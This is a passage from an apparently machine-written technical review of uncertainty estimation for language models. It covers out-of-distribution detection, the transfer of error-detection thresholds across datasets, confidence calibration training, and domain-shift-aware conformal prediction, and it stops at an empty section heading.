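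BERT was nevertheless much better than the LSTM-based models at recognising that the Danish tweets were unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 86% compared with their 50% to 65%. It could tell a tweet from a news report but was poor at telling which words in the tweet it had labelled wrongly. The uncertainty estimates on the tweets were most informative for the models with the smallest training sets, so more training data could make the estimates worse. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning gradually erases features that would have signalled uncertainty. The tasks required only labels, and BERT is thousands of times smaller than some chatbots, so whether this also happens in those chatbots is an open question.

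### Attempts with large language models

Training ten large language models from scratch to compare their answers would be far too expensive. Bayesian methods for such models usually vary a small set of added parameters instead. According to *Dist2ill* (2025), the uncertainty estimates improve with more parameter samples, but drawing many samples makes the methods hard to use in practice. Variants of one model also share its pre-training, so they may all make the same guess about something that training didn't cover, much as models with a common base tend to give the same wrong answers.

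Evidential methods, which include Prior Networks, avoid this extra computation by getting the spread from a single pass through one network. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), an evidential model is meant to give high evidence for the correct class and high "vacuity", or lack of evidence, on unfamiliar inputs. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts a pre-trained model into an evidential one, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce another model's uncertainty.

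*Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the approach to predicting the next word fragment, the basic task of language models. In an experiment with synthetic data, the model's total evidence rose with exposure to contexts whose training labels it had received, but not with exposure to random contexts whose labels the researchers had withheld. This is encouraging, because merely having seen a string of words is no reason to be confident about what follows it. But the result is far from showing that the method can flag unfamiliar requests among a chatbot's real queries. Uncertainty about the next fragment can also reflect a choice between synonyms, a problem that semantic entropy addresses by grouping whole answers by meaning.

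A warning that a model may not be able to handle a query is most useful before the model starts its answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task of estimating this before an answer is generated, and notes that most methods instead score an answer the model has already given. One exception is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to estimate how much the model has learned about a particular person or thing. This is closer to what a user needs than a general measure of unfamiliarity, since a model that has learned a great deal about leases may still have learned nothing about a particular landlord.

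### What lies outside a web-scale training set

Malinin and Gales could use CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data because they knew exactly what was in CIFAR-10. Outsiders can't say with confidence what is missing from a commercial language model's training data, and even its developers may find it hard. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is also unclear in principle. Ulmer and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar text could be in a different language or dialect, from a different group of authors, or in a new genre. A recipe in the form of a sonnet may be new as a whole, even though the training data contains thousands of recipes and sonnets.

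The difficulty is less severe when the training distribution is known. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks trained on artificial datasets to analyse tables of data. Because the rule that generates these datasets is known, one can in theory define the fraction of real tasks that it could have produced. Pre-training does not constrain how the networks behave on the remaining tasks, and the researchers expect the networks in an ensemble to disagree more there. They also note that disagreement on real data reflects both this mismatch between real tasks and the artificial data and uncertainty that more pre-training would remove.

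The developer of a language model can choose a narrower reference set. A firm that fine-tunes a small model on its customer messages knows what they contain, so it can detect requests for a product that none of them mentions. The base model may still have learned about the product from web text, so detecting such a request is a reason to test the model on similar ones, not proof that it will fail.

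### Whether detectors ask the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. These detectors rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. They measure either how uncertain the classifier is about which label to choose or how far an input's internal features lie from those seen in training. But the classifier may not learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input, because its training only favors features that help separate the familiar classes.

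Li and colleagues showed this by training a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. The features it had learned for cats fitted dogs almost perfectly, and a detector based on them scored 53.7%, barely above chance. Familiar inputs can also cause false alarms. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, contain several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Uncertainty scores separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%.

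When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a detector can miss most of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, but on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. If a chatbot's detector worked equally well on 10,000 queries, 200 of them unfamiliar, it would flag fewer than 80 of the unfamiliar queries and 490 of the familiar ones, so fewer than one in seven warnings would be correct.

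#### Remedies that fall short

Prior Networks address part of this criticism by also training on unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues tested related remedies and found that how well they work depends heavily on the examples chosen. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

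They also tested outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give all classes equal probabilities for unfamiliar images. It improved detection in most tests but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Similarly, a chatbot trained to be unsure about everything unusual may do worse on misspelt or oddly worded requests that it could have handled. Prior Networks use a flat Dirichlet and not just equal probabilities, so the effect on accuracy may differ. Malinin and Gales report that errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose only slightly, from 8.0% to 8.5%, but they did not test altered images.

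Ensembles and other measures of model uncertainty have a different weakness. With unlimited familiar data, the network's parameters would become certain and model uncertainty would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a Bayesian detector got worse as its training data grew, which resembles what Ulmer's group saw with Danish tweets.

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training data, but a low density doesn't show that the input came from elsewhere. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones come from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the familiar distribution. Yet 2 is about 7 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about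 400 times less probable. The useful quantity is therefore the ratio of the two densities, and computing it requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar source.

#### When low uncertainty is correct

The criticism is less convincing when the aim is to predict errors. Li and colleagues trained BART, a language model from 2019, on Multi-NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they gave it sentence pairs from a similar dataset, SNLI, more than 95% were classed as familiar based on its uncertainty scores. They count this as a failure, but SNLI sets the same task with different sentences, so a model that has learned the task may well answer correctly and should then be confident. The result for QNLI, where at least 92% were classed as familiar, is more worrying because QNLI sets a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

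A company with logs can also measure how often its model's answers are wrong, which Li and colleagues consider the right question. OpenAI's detector distinguished benchmark transcripts from real conversations almost perfectly, but it did not measure how often the model's answers were wrong. Li and colleagues recommend that developers decide whether they want a model to detect a shift or cope with it, and they think coping is often the better goal under covariate shift.

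Familiar inputs can cause errors too. Zhang, Veselovsky and McCoy (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied simple tasks such as counting and forming acronyms. Language models sometimes fail at these because they favour word sequences that were common in training. Telling the model not to rely on its prior knowledge greatly improved the results, so it already had the information it needed. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably miss such errors, because they are caused by familiar text.

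### Queries that the benchmark lacks

Distributional uncertainty should be higher for a query missing from a benchmark only if the query is also unlike the training data in a way that affects the answer. The table applies this criterion to five queries that an exam-style benchmark would probably not contain.

| Query | Familiar from training? | Uncertainty that should rise | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
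| How to unblock a sink | Yes | None | Answer |
| The exact weight of a watermelon | Yes | Data | Give a range |
| What illness fits a few vague symptoms | Yes | Data | Ask for more details |
| How to fix an error in a firm's private software | No | Distributional | Consult the manual or a person |
| Who the finance minister is, just after a change | Yes | Often none, judging by the words alone | Search for current information |

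In the sink example, a buyer should trust the benchmark score less because the benchmark lacks similar questions, but that gap should not lower the model's confidence in its answer.

The distributional uncertainty score should be higher for the private software because the model has no relevant experience and more careful wording won't supply it. The score should still fall if the user pastes in the manual and the model can follow it. Small fine-tuned models will meet unfamiliar subjects more often than large general ones.

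Asking who the finance minister is after the minister has changed is an example of concept shift, and it is the hardest case for any method that looks only at the input. Thousands of training documents name the former minister, so a Prior Network would probably output a sharp distribution around the wrong name.

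## Error-detection thresholds set on one dataset and used on another

To act on any uncertainty score, software needs a threshold. For example, it might send every answer that scores above 0.6 to a person. Developers usually set the threshold by grading the answers in a calibration set and choosing the value that catches enough of the wrong ones. A threshold set on benchmark questions may catch a much larger or smaller share of the errors in answers to users than it did on the benchmark. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tests how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores work on datasets other than the ones used to set them.

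### Where the scores come from

The simplest scores use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Length-normalised scoring averages the logarithms of these probabilities. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.71 per token. A lower value means more uncertainty.

Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. The model answers the question several times (five in these tests), and a smaller language model groups the answers that imply one another. The score is the average of −ln P over the groups, where P is a group's probability. The score is 0 if one group has all the probability and about 0.92 if two groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

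Some methods measure agreement using only the text of the sampled answers, so they also work with chatbots that don't provide probabilities. Degree-matrix uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity over all ordered pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If four of five answers match perfectly and the fifth is completely different, 17 of the 25 pairs match and the score is 0.32.

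Other methods use the model's internal activations. SAPLMA is a small classifier that uses the activation on the last token of an answer to estimate whether the answer is true. It is trained on graded answers and needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

Researchers can also ask the model about its own answer. For P(True), they show the model its answer along with some alternatives, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence score. For verbalised confidence, they ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

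### Good order, wrong threshold

Researchers usually judge these scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, but a fixed threshold may then flag too many right answers as errors.

| | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | AUROC | Flagged by a threshold of 0.55 |
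|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 94% | 3 of 4 wrong, 0 of 4 right |
| User queries | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 94% | 4 of 4 wrong, 2 of 4 right |

In both rows, the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs. But on the user queries, the threshold also sends half of the correct answers to a reviewer. If all the scores had fallen by 0.3 instead, the threshold would have caught no errors. A threshold of 0.85 would restore the original performance on the user queries, but finding it requires graded answers to those queries.

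Changing datasets can also change how the scores rank right and wrong answers. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity, another way of averaging token probabilities. With Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was about 82% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 32% to 37% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts. Right answers on CoQA usually had higher perplexity than wrong ones, so raising or lowering the threshold would not have helped. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 80% on both datasets with this model, but with Qwen2.5-7B it fell from about 81% on TriviaQA to between 60% and 63% on CoQA.

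### Moving thresholds between datasets

To measure how well a threshold carries over, Bakman and colleagues start with a target recall r*, the share of wrong answers that the threshold should catch. They find the threshold that achieves r* on 500 calibration questions, apply it to 1,000 test questions and record the actual recall r. The average recall error is

average of |r* − r| over all targets from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001

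An error of 0.10 means recall differs from its target by 10 percentage points on average. The highest possible error is 0.5, which occurs if every threshold flags all the wrong answers or none of them.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The calibration dataset is listed before each arrow and the test dataset after it. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

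| Score | TriviaQA → TriviaQA | Natural Questions → TriviaQA | GSM8K → TriviaQA | TriviaQA → GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.115 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.260 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.216 |

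With thresholds set on TriviaQA itself, P(True) and semantic entropy both had an error of 0.035. Chance alone would produce an error of about 0.03 if 30% of the answers were wrong, because the calibration set would then contain only 150 wrong answers. With thresholds from GSM8K, the error rose to 0.255 for P(True) but only to 0.073 for semantic entropy.

Only four of the 19 scores had an error below 0.10 in every test, including those with a second model, GPT-4o-mini. They were semantic entropy, two versions of a score based on how far apart the sampled answers are, and MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. LARS, a small network, was trained on graded answers to questions from all three datasets, but its error with GPT-4o-mini was still 0.289 when thresholds moved from GSM8K to TriviaQA and 0.395 in the other direction.

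A score can have a low recall error without being useful. Random numbers would have almost no recall error, because their distribution is the same on every dataset, but they wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a threshold could keep its recall while flagging many more correct answers. Both models are old, and the errors may differ in size on newer ones.

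### Typos, chat history and instructions to sound confident

Bakman and colleagues also made the questions more like those in a real chat by changing one or two characters at random, or by putting three earlier questions and answers before the current one. Neither change harmed most of the scores much, though chat history weakened one based on the model's attention patterns. Earlier maths problems improved some scores when the next question was also about maths.

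These tests used a measure that, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't show whether typos or chat history would make a fixed threshold less reliable. The changes were also milder than leaving out a symptom, which participants in the Oxford trial often did.

Telling the model to answer confidently and without hesitation did more damage, especially to the probability-based scores with GPT-4o-mini. Scores based on agreement between samples were less affected. The researchers designed this instruction as an attack, but a company might give its chatbot a similar one for style. The company should therefore calibrate its threshold with the instructions its live product uses.

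A long answer, such as a biography, can contain both true and false claims, so detecting its errors takes extra steps. The best method that Bakman and colleagues tried splits the answer into claims, writes a question for each claim and has the model answer that question. If the new answer matches the claim, the claim gets the new answer's uncertainty score. Otherwise, the claim is treated as highly uncertain. The scores were still clearly less accurate than those for short trivia answers, which matters because many users ask for paragraphs.

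### Confidence trained on mathematics

Another approach is to train a model to state a confidence that matches its accuracy on any task. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, in which the model states its chance of success before it answers. During training, the model answers each question several times. If it states a confidence s and a share p of its answers are right, the confidence earns a reward of −(s − p)². Correct answers earn a separate reward.

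They trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths and tested them on maths, code and factual questions. They compared CoCA with a probe (a small network that takes the model's activations as input) and an assessor (a second language model that is given only the question). The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

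| Source of confidence | Maths | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Assessor | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The probe was well calibrated on maths but very poorly calibrated on code, which was far from its training data. The model solved 77% of the code problems, but the probe's results are consistent with a confidence of only about 6% on nearly all of them.

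Despite CoCA's advantage elsewhere, the probe had a lower error on factual questions. The smallest CoCA model also solved fewer of the code problems (47%) than the model that the probe and assessor used (57%).

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, ran an experiment that may explain why probes transfer poorly. They trained a confidence estimator on graded answers but replaced each answer with an incorrect one while keeping the original grade. The estimator could then learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong, yet it did about as well as a probe. A probe may therefore learn mostly which topics are hard, which doesn't help with a new topic. Estimators worked better when training also adjusted the language model's own features, and these estimators transferred well between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

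#### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 30,000 maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Each model learns its confidence before reasoning from the share of its sampled answers that are right, and its confidence after reasoning from whether the particular answer it gave is right. The table shows the calibration error of the confidence stated after reasoning on new maths problems (BigMathDigits), difficult science questions (GPQA) and two sets of factual questions.

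| Test | 7B model before training | 7B with CALIBER | 30B model before training | 30B with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

The improvement carried over to all three new tests, but the errors on SimpleQA remained large. Both models answered only about 5% of its questions correctly, while their average stated confidences, inferred from the errors, were still roughly 35% and 45%. A rival training method had a slightly lower SimpleQA error with the larger model (0.374), but it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

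A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence is almost useless for finding wrong answers. When Finlay and colleagues trained the 30B model with a simplified version of CoCA, its calibration error on BigMathDigits was 0.023, but its AUROC was 51%. The results on all four tests are consistent with the model stating about 80% confidence on every question.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Constant confidence that fits both |
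|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 82.8% | 2.3 points | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 19.0 points | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 18.3 points | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 75.6 points | 80.5% |

A confidence of 80% happened to suit the maths test, and the calibration error grew on the other tests as accuracy fell.

#### Agreement in place of labels

Grading answers is expensive, so *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method that calibrates confidence without knowing the correct answers. The model answers each question twice, and the method records only whether the two answers agree. It then fits a curve that converts an existing score, such as average token probability, into the expected rate of agreement. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

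Fitting a recalibration curve cut the calibration error of token probabilities from 0.102 to 0.045 when the calibration and test questions came from the same maths dataset. When the researchers fitted the curve on one maths dataset and used it on another, the error was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the raw probabilities. The curve did help when transferred across groups of languages (0.135 to 0.081) and across question-answering datasets (0.290 to 0.180). A version that learns a new score from the model's activations did better than the raw probabilities in all three transfers.

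A company could fit such a curve on its own users' queries, since fitting it requires no answer key. But two matching answers can both be wrong, as when a model names the previous finance minister both times.

### Current leading models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and found that stated confidence varies greatly between leading models. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models in the test, so a newer model isn't always better calibrated.

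The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for a difference in calibration is weak, because Gemini's Brier score equals Claude's to three decimal places and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a clearer case of overconfidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. With clean evidence, the 123 answers in this range averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

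Confidence was much less accurate on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It solved 9 of the 87 valid problems (10.3%), a remarkable result for open conjectures, but its estimates averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions.

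The model's estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 71%, though with only nine successes the margin of error is about 20 points. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the ranking to decide which problems to try first, but a 75% threshold would not select problems the model usually solves.

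### Recalibrating on users' queries

Bakman and colleagues moved thresholds from one benchmark to another, and the tests of CoCA, CALIBER and agreement-based calibration did the same with confidence scores. None of them tested on user traffic. Going from trivia to school maths may be a bigger change than many companies will face, but users mix subjects and often make requests with no single correct answer. A company can't tell from these studies how far off its own threshold will be.

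The direct solution is to draw a random sample of recent user queries, have people grade the model's answers, and use those graded answers to set the threshold. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to train a confidence estimator that beat simpler methods, and that gains were smaller beyond about 5,000. Checking a threshold also takes a fairly large sample, because only the wrong answers count towards recall. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, assuming that 20% of answers are wrong and that the threshold catches 90% of them.

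| Graded answers | Wrong answers among them | Margin for accuracy | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | ±8 points | ±13 points |
| 500 | 100 | ±3.5 points | ±6 points |
| 2,000 | 400 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

Scores often run higher on some kinds of query than on others, so a separate threshold for each kind can help. But dividing 500 graded answers equally among ten kinds leaves only about 10 wrong answers in each, which increases the margin of error for recall to about 19 percentage points. It makes sense to set separate thresholds first for the most common kinds of query and those where a mistake would be serious, and to use a shared threshold for the rest. Conformal prediction can use a graded sample to provide a guarantee about sets of answers, which an ordinary threshold does not provide.

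If grading is too expensive, a company can use its unlabelled queries to recalibrate the confidence scores. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on graded benchmark answers, applied it to unlabelled questions from the new source, and adjusted the original confidence scores to match the probe's estimates. In six tests, this lowered the average squared error by 5% to 16% compared with calibrating on the old source's labels. The method works only if the probe's errors roughly cancel out at each level of confidence, so the company still needs some graded answers to check the result.

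Recalibration can't recover information that the score lacks. In an example from Dey and colleagues, every answer has a confidence score of 80% and 80% of the answers are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. Catching these errors requires another signal, such as whether the question requires converting units of time.

### Accepting an answer, asking or passing it on

If a model's confidence is calibrated, a company can choose its threshold by cost. Suppose human review costs €5 per answer and acting on a wrong answer costs €50. Accepting an answer with confidence p costs an average of (1 − p) × €50, which is less than the cost of review only if p is above 90%. If a model stated 98% confidence in every answer but 17% were wrong, the company would accept them all at an average cost of €8.50 each, compared with €5 for review.

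A tiny change in confidence can matter near the threshold. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests with the same ratio of costs, recalibration lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. A company should compare the total cost of its decisions before and after recalibration, as well as the calibration error.

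The best way to handle a doubtful answer depends on why the model's sampled answers disagree. If they disagree because the user left something out, a follow-up question could resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree after the user has given the missing details, the model probably lacks the knowledge and should pass the question to a person or decline to answer.

The company can also show the model's confidence to users and let them decide. Kapoor and colleagues tried this with 181 people who took a multiple-choice exam with a model's help. Participants mostly ignored the confidence when it was random, but relied more on confident answers when it was informative. This helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

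## Prediction sets reweighted towards the queries users send

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, a share known as coverage. A threshold that caught 90% of the errors in a graded sample has no such guarantee for the next thousand queries. Conformal prediction needs only a few hundred graded questions and works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but its guarantee assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the graded ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to preserve coverage when the sources differ.

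### How a prediction set gets its guarantee

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses a trained model and a calibration set of n questions with known answers. Each question gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the right answer is implausible according to the model. In multiple-choice tests, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set for a new question contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the nine calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the target is 80%, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is 0.8, so the set includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives the six options of a new question 50%, 22%, 12%, 8%,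 5% and 3%, the set contains the first two.

The right answer to the new question also has a score, which is still unknown. If the new question is exchangeable with the other nine, meaning that all orders of the ten are equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The score falls at or below the threshold when it ranks among the lowest eight, which happens 80% of the time. This coverage doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a poor model needs larger sets than a good one to achieve it.

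The 80% is an average over all questions and all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 500 calibration questions and a 90% target, coverage from one calibration set will usually lie between about 87% and 93%. Coverage can also vary widely between kinds of question. A threshold might cover 96% of exam questions and only 66% of practical ones, which averages 90% on a benchmark with four exam questions for every practical one. If users ask for the reverse mix, coverage falls to 0.2 × 96 + 0.8 × 66 = 72%. A shift towards easier questions would raise coverage above the target, and the sets would be larger than necessary.

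Calibrating on graded user queries restores the guarantee until the queries change again. Reweighting is for developers who have graded benchmark questions but only ungraded user queries.

### From user prompts to weights

Lin and colleagues build on a 2019 method by Tibshirani and others that weights each calibration score by its question's density ratio, which is how much more common such a question is in user traffic than in the calibration set. If the ratios are correct and there is no concept shift, the coverage guarantee holds again. But nobody can reliably estimate these ratios from raw text, and a single unusual prompt can have a ratio so large that its prediction set has to include every answer. The new method addresses both problems in six steps.

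1. An embedding model converts the calibration prompts and a batch of ungraded user prompts into embeddings of 384 numbers each.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two sources apart. For each prompt it estimates p, the probability that the prompt came from a user.
3. The density ratio is p/(1 − p), multiplied by the number of calibration prompts and divided by the number of user prompts.
4. Each calibration question's ratio becomes its weight wᵢ. A further weight λ, the regulariser, stands in for the new question's own ratio. By default it equals the largest wᵢ.
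5. Each calibration score gets the share wᵢ/(Σwⱼ + λ) of the total weight, and an imaginary score of infinity gets the share λ/(Σwⱼ + λ). The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the bottom, reach 1 − α.
6. The prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. One threshold serves the whole batch of user queries.

If there are 1,000 calibration prompts and 500 user prompts, a calibration prompt with p = 50% gets a weight of 1 × 2 = 2, and one with p = 20% gets 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The infinite score represents the new question, whose true score might be higher than any in the calibration set. If all the weights and λ equal 1, the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

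#### The nine scores again

Suppose the three highest of the nine scores belong to questions like those users ask and get a weight of 2, while the other six get 0.5. The weights add up to 9, and adding λ = 2 brings the total to 11. Scores up to 0.8 hold 7/11 ≈ 64% of the weight and scores up to 0.9 hold 9/11 ≈ 82%, so the 80% threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The set for the question with six options now also includes the answer with 12% probability.

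At a target of 90%, the nine scores together have too little weight, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes all six answers. The set is certain to contain the right answer, but it doesn't narrow the user's choices. An infinite threshold is a sign that too few calibration questions resemble the users' questions to support a 90% claim.

The table shows how the thresholds depend on which scores have large weights and on the number of scores. The larger calibration set has a hundred copies of each of the nine scores.

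| Calibration scores | Which scores have weight 2 | 80% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None (all weights are 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 | Highest third | 0.9 | Infinite |
| 9 | Lowest third | 0.9 | Infinite |
| 900 | None (all weights are 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 900 | Highest third | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 900 | Lowest third | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With nine scores, the threshold rises even when users' questions resemble the easiest third of the calibration set, because the regulariser has 18% of the weight. With 900 scores, the regulariser has only 0.2% of the weight, and the threshold falls, as expected.

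The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², summarises how much the weighting reduces the usable data. For the nine weighted scores it is 81/13.5 = 6. Lin and colleagues prove that, with an effective sample size of N, the regulariser's share lies between 1/(N + 1) and 1/(√N + 1). At a 90% target, the set therefore always includes every answer if N is below 9, and the threshold is always finite if N is at least 81.

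#### What remains of the guarantee

Replacing the new question's ratio with λ prevents one odd prompt from making its set useless, but the exact guarantee is lost. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a penalty. The penalty is up to twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each calibration question's score and the new question's. If every distance were 0.05, a 90% target would guarantee only about 80% coverage. A developer can't calculate the penalty because that requires the correct answers to users' questions.

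The bound shows that coverage depends more on the scores than on the prompts. If a model gives right answers similar plausibility scores on sink questions and exam questions, coverage will hold even though the two kinds of prompt have nothing in common.

### Results across 272 pairs of subjects

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a version of MMLU with 10,000 six-option questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. They used 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, and aimed for 90% coverage.

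With every model, the standard method's coverage fell well short of 90% on some pairs of subjects, and with several models it fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made severe shortfalls rarer, while enlarging the sets only modestly. Results were similar with three different embedding models and three types of classifier. Setting λ below the largest weight left more pairs short of the target, and setting it at two or five times the largest weight made the sets much bigger but barely improved coverage.

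Coverage rose most where the standard method had failed worst and hardly changed where it was already adequate. Lin and colleagues argue from this that their method is more selective than simply enlarging every set, which would also raise coverage. But uniformly larger sets would produce some of the same pattern, because a pair with 70% coverage has far more room to improve than one with 95%. The nine-score example also shows that the regulariser can raise a threshold when the questions have become easier. A fairer test would compare the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter target, chosen so that both methods produce sets of the same average size.

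The shift tested in the experiment is also between exam subjects, with all questions in the same format. It doesn't include the looser wording, missing details and writing requests that distinguish user queries from benchmark questions.

### What the weights can and cannot correct

The method needs a batch of user prompts large enough to train the classifier, so it can't help with the first query to a new service. As the prompts change, the developer has to collect new ones and recalculate the threshold.

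Like any reweighting, this method also needs overlap between the benchmark questions and users' queries. OpenAI's detector distinguished benchmark transcripts from real conversations almost every time, and when a classifier can separate prompts that easily, few calibration questions get a useful weight.

The threshold can be finite even when this problem exists. Because λ is the largest weight, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. If users asked only about subjects absent from the calibration set, every calibration question might get a weight of 0.01, and the threshold would be the same as if every weight were 1. The average weight is a better check, because it should be close to 1 when the calibration set includes every kind of user query, as it is in the nine-score example. An average of 0.6 suggests that about 40% of user queries are of kinds the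 calibration set lacks.

Some methods try to screen out such queries one at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *SConU* that earlier conformal methods often miss outliers that violate exchangeability, so the share of sets without the right answer can exceed any limit. Including more answers does little to help with these queries. Zhou and Cheng (2025) point out in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* that high coverage targets can produce excessively large sets for queries the model cannot answer.

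Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift. If the right answer to a question has changed, the question keeps its weight, but its calibration score is now wrong because it was computed from the old answer.

The embedding must capture what makes a question hard for the model, which is the easiest requirement to overlook. These embeddings group prompts mainly by meaning. A description of an illness that omits the decisive symptom may therefore lie very close to a complete one, and the classifier would give both about the same weight. The threshold would then reflect the topics users ask about but not how badly they describe their problems.

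### Mixtures of known subjects

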